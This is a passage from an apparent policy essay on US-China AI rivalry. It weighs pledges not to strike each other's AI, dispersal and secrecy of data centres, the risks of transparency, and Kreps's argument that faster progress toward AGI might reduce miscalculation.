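Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI. He does not expect the promise to be enough, so he would add better intelligence about Chinese AI, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and above all resilience, which includes hiding, dispersing and defending AI facilities. Dispersal raises the strike threshold by making an attack less likely to succeed. With C at 20 and L at 100, cutting the chance of success from 50% to 25% raises the threshold from 40% to 80%.

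Some of this advice conflicts. Mazarr wants the United States to know as much as possible about Chinese AI, which would be harder if China also hid its data centres. He compares resilience to the secure nuclear forces that kept the peace in the Cold War. But a hidden missile submarine was plainly there to retaliate, while a hidden data centre might be a harmless backup or the project the rival fears. Defending known sites would cause less suspicion than building secret ones.

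The strategy of resilience and military counters that Frelinger and Mueller call Rideout relies less on trust. They want the United States to be able to avoid disaster whatever course the race to AGI takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. The strategy is attractive because it needs neither a rival's cooperation nor an accurate estimate of how close the rival is to AGI. But planners would still have to guess which weapons to prepare for, and an unexpected jump in capability could come before the defences were ready.

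### What openness gives away

A state could prevent some false alarms by voluntarily publishing test results or allowing visits to its data centres. But information that reassures a rival can also help it steal a model or attack data centres. Demonstrating that a model is harmless may reveal how it works, and a rival can use a list of data centres to choose targets. In 2025 the United States bombed enrichment plants that Iran had declared to inspectors.

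Former American officials said in July 2026 that AI safety talks could give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). The prospect of that insight is an equally good reason for Washington to talk and for Beijing to say little.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that AI's civilian and military uses are so entangled that inspectors would have to look into a country's economic secrets as well as its military ones. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example by using separate hardware. This would help to tell a weapon from a product, but it would not settle the fear behind MAIM, because a purely commercial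 company could build AI that automates its own research.

Companies could disclose some facts that would reassure rivals but be of little use to a thief. For example, if a company disclosed what share of its computing power served customers, a rival could more easily tell a cloud service from a race to AGI. But the rival would need a way to check the figure without seeing everything else, and Patell and Guest say the technology for verifying claims about AI is still at an early stage.

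### Would faster progress be safer?

In the same collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster progress could reduce the danger of miscalculation. She thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, when states are unsure what their rivals can do or what would provoke them. She compares it to 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty led to repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union. In her view, faster development would bring AGI sooner and so shorten the dangerous period, and AGI could then help governments predict how a rival would interpret their actions.

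Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it is much closer, the uncertain period will be short anyway, and hurrying would gain less. Her argument also depends on rivals being able to see test results, computing power and other signs of progress. She accepts that a state that opened up while its rival stayed secret could be at a disadvantage. A fast race makes this risk worse, because secrecy is most valuable to a state that expects to take the lead soon. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, objects that fierce competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will grow as AI improves.

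A faster transition also leaves less time to check alarms. If a state gets one false alarm a year, it will get four during a four-year transition and only two during a two-year one, which favours Kreps. But if checks expose 90% of false alarms at the slower pace and only 50% at the faster pace, then on average 0.4 false alarms would go undetected in the slow transition and one in the fast transition.

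Greater clarity about who is ahead can also be dangerous. The exposure of Khrushchev's missile bluff may have helped cause the Cuban missile crisis. A state that could see it was losing the AI race might be more tempted to attack than one that still hoped it was ahead.
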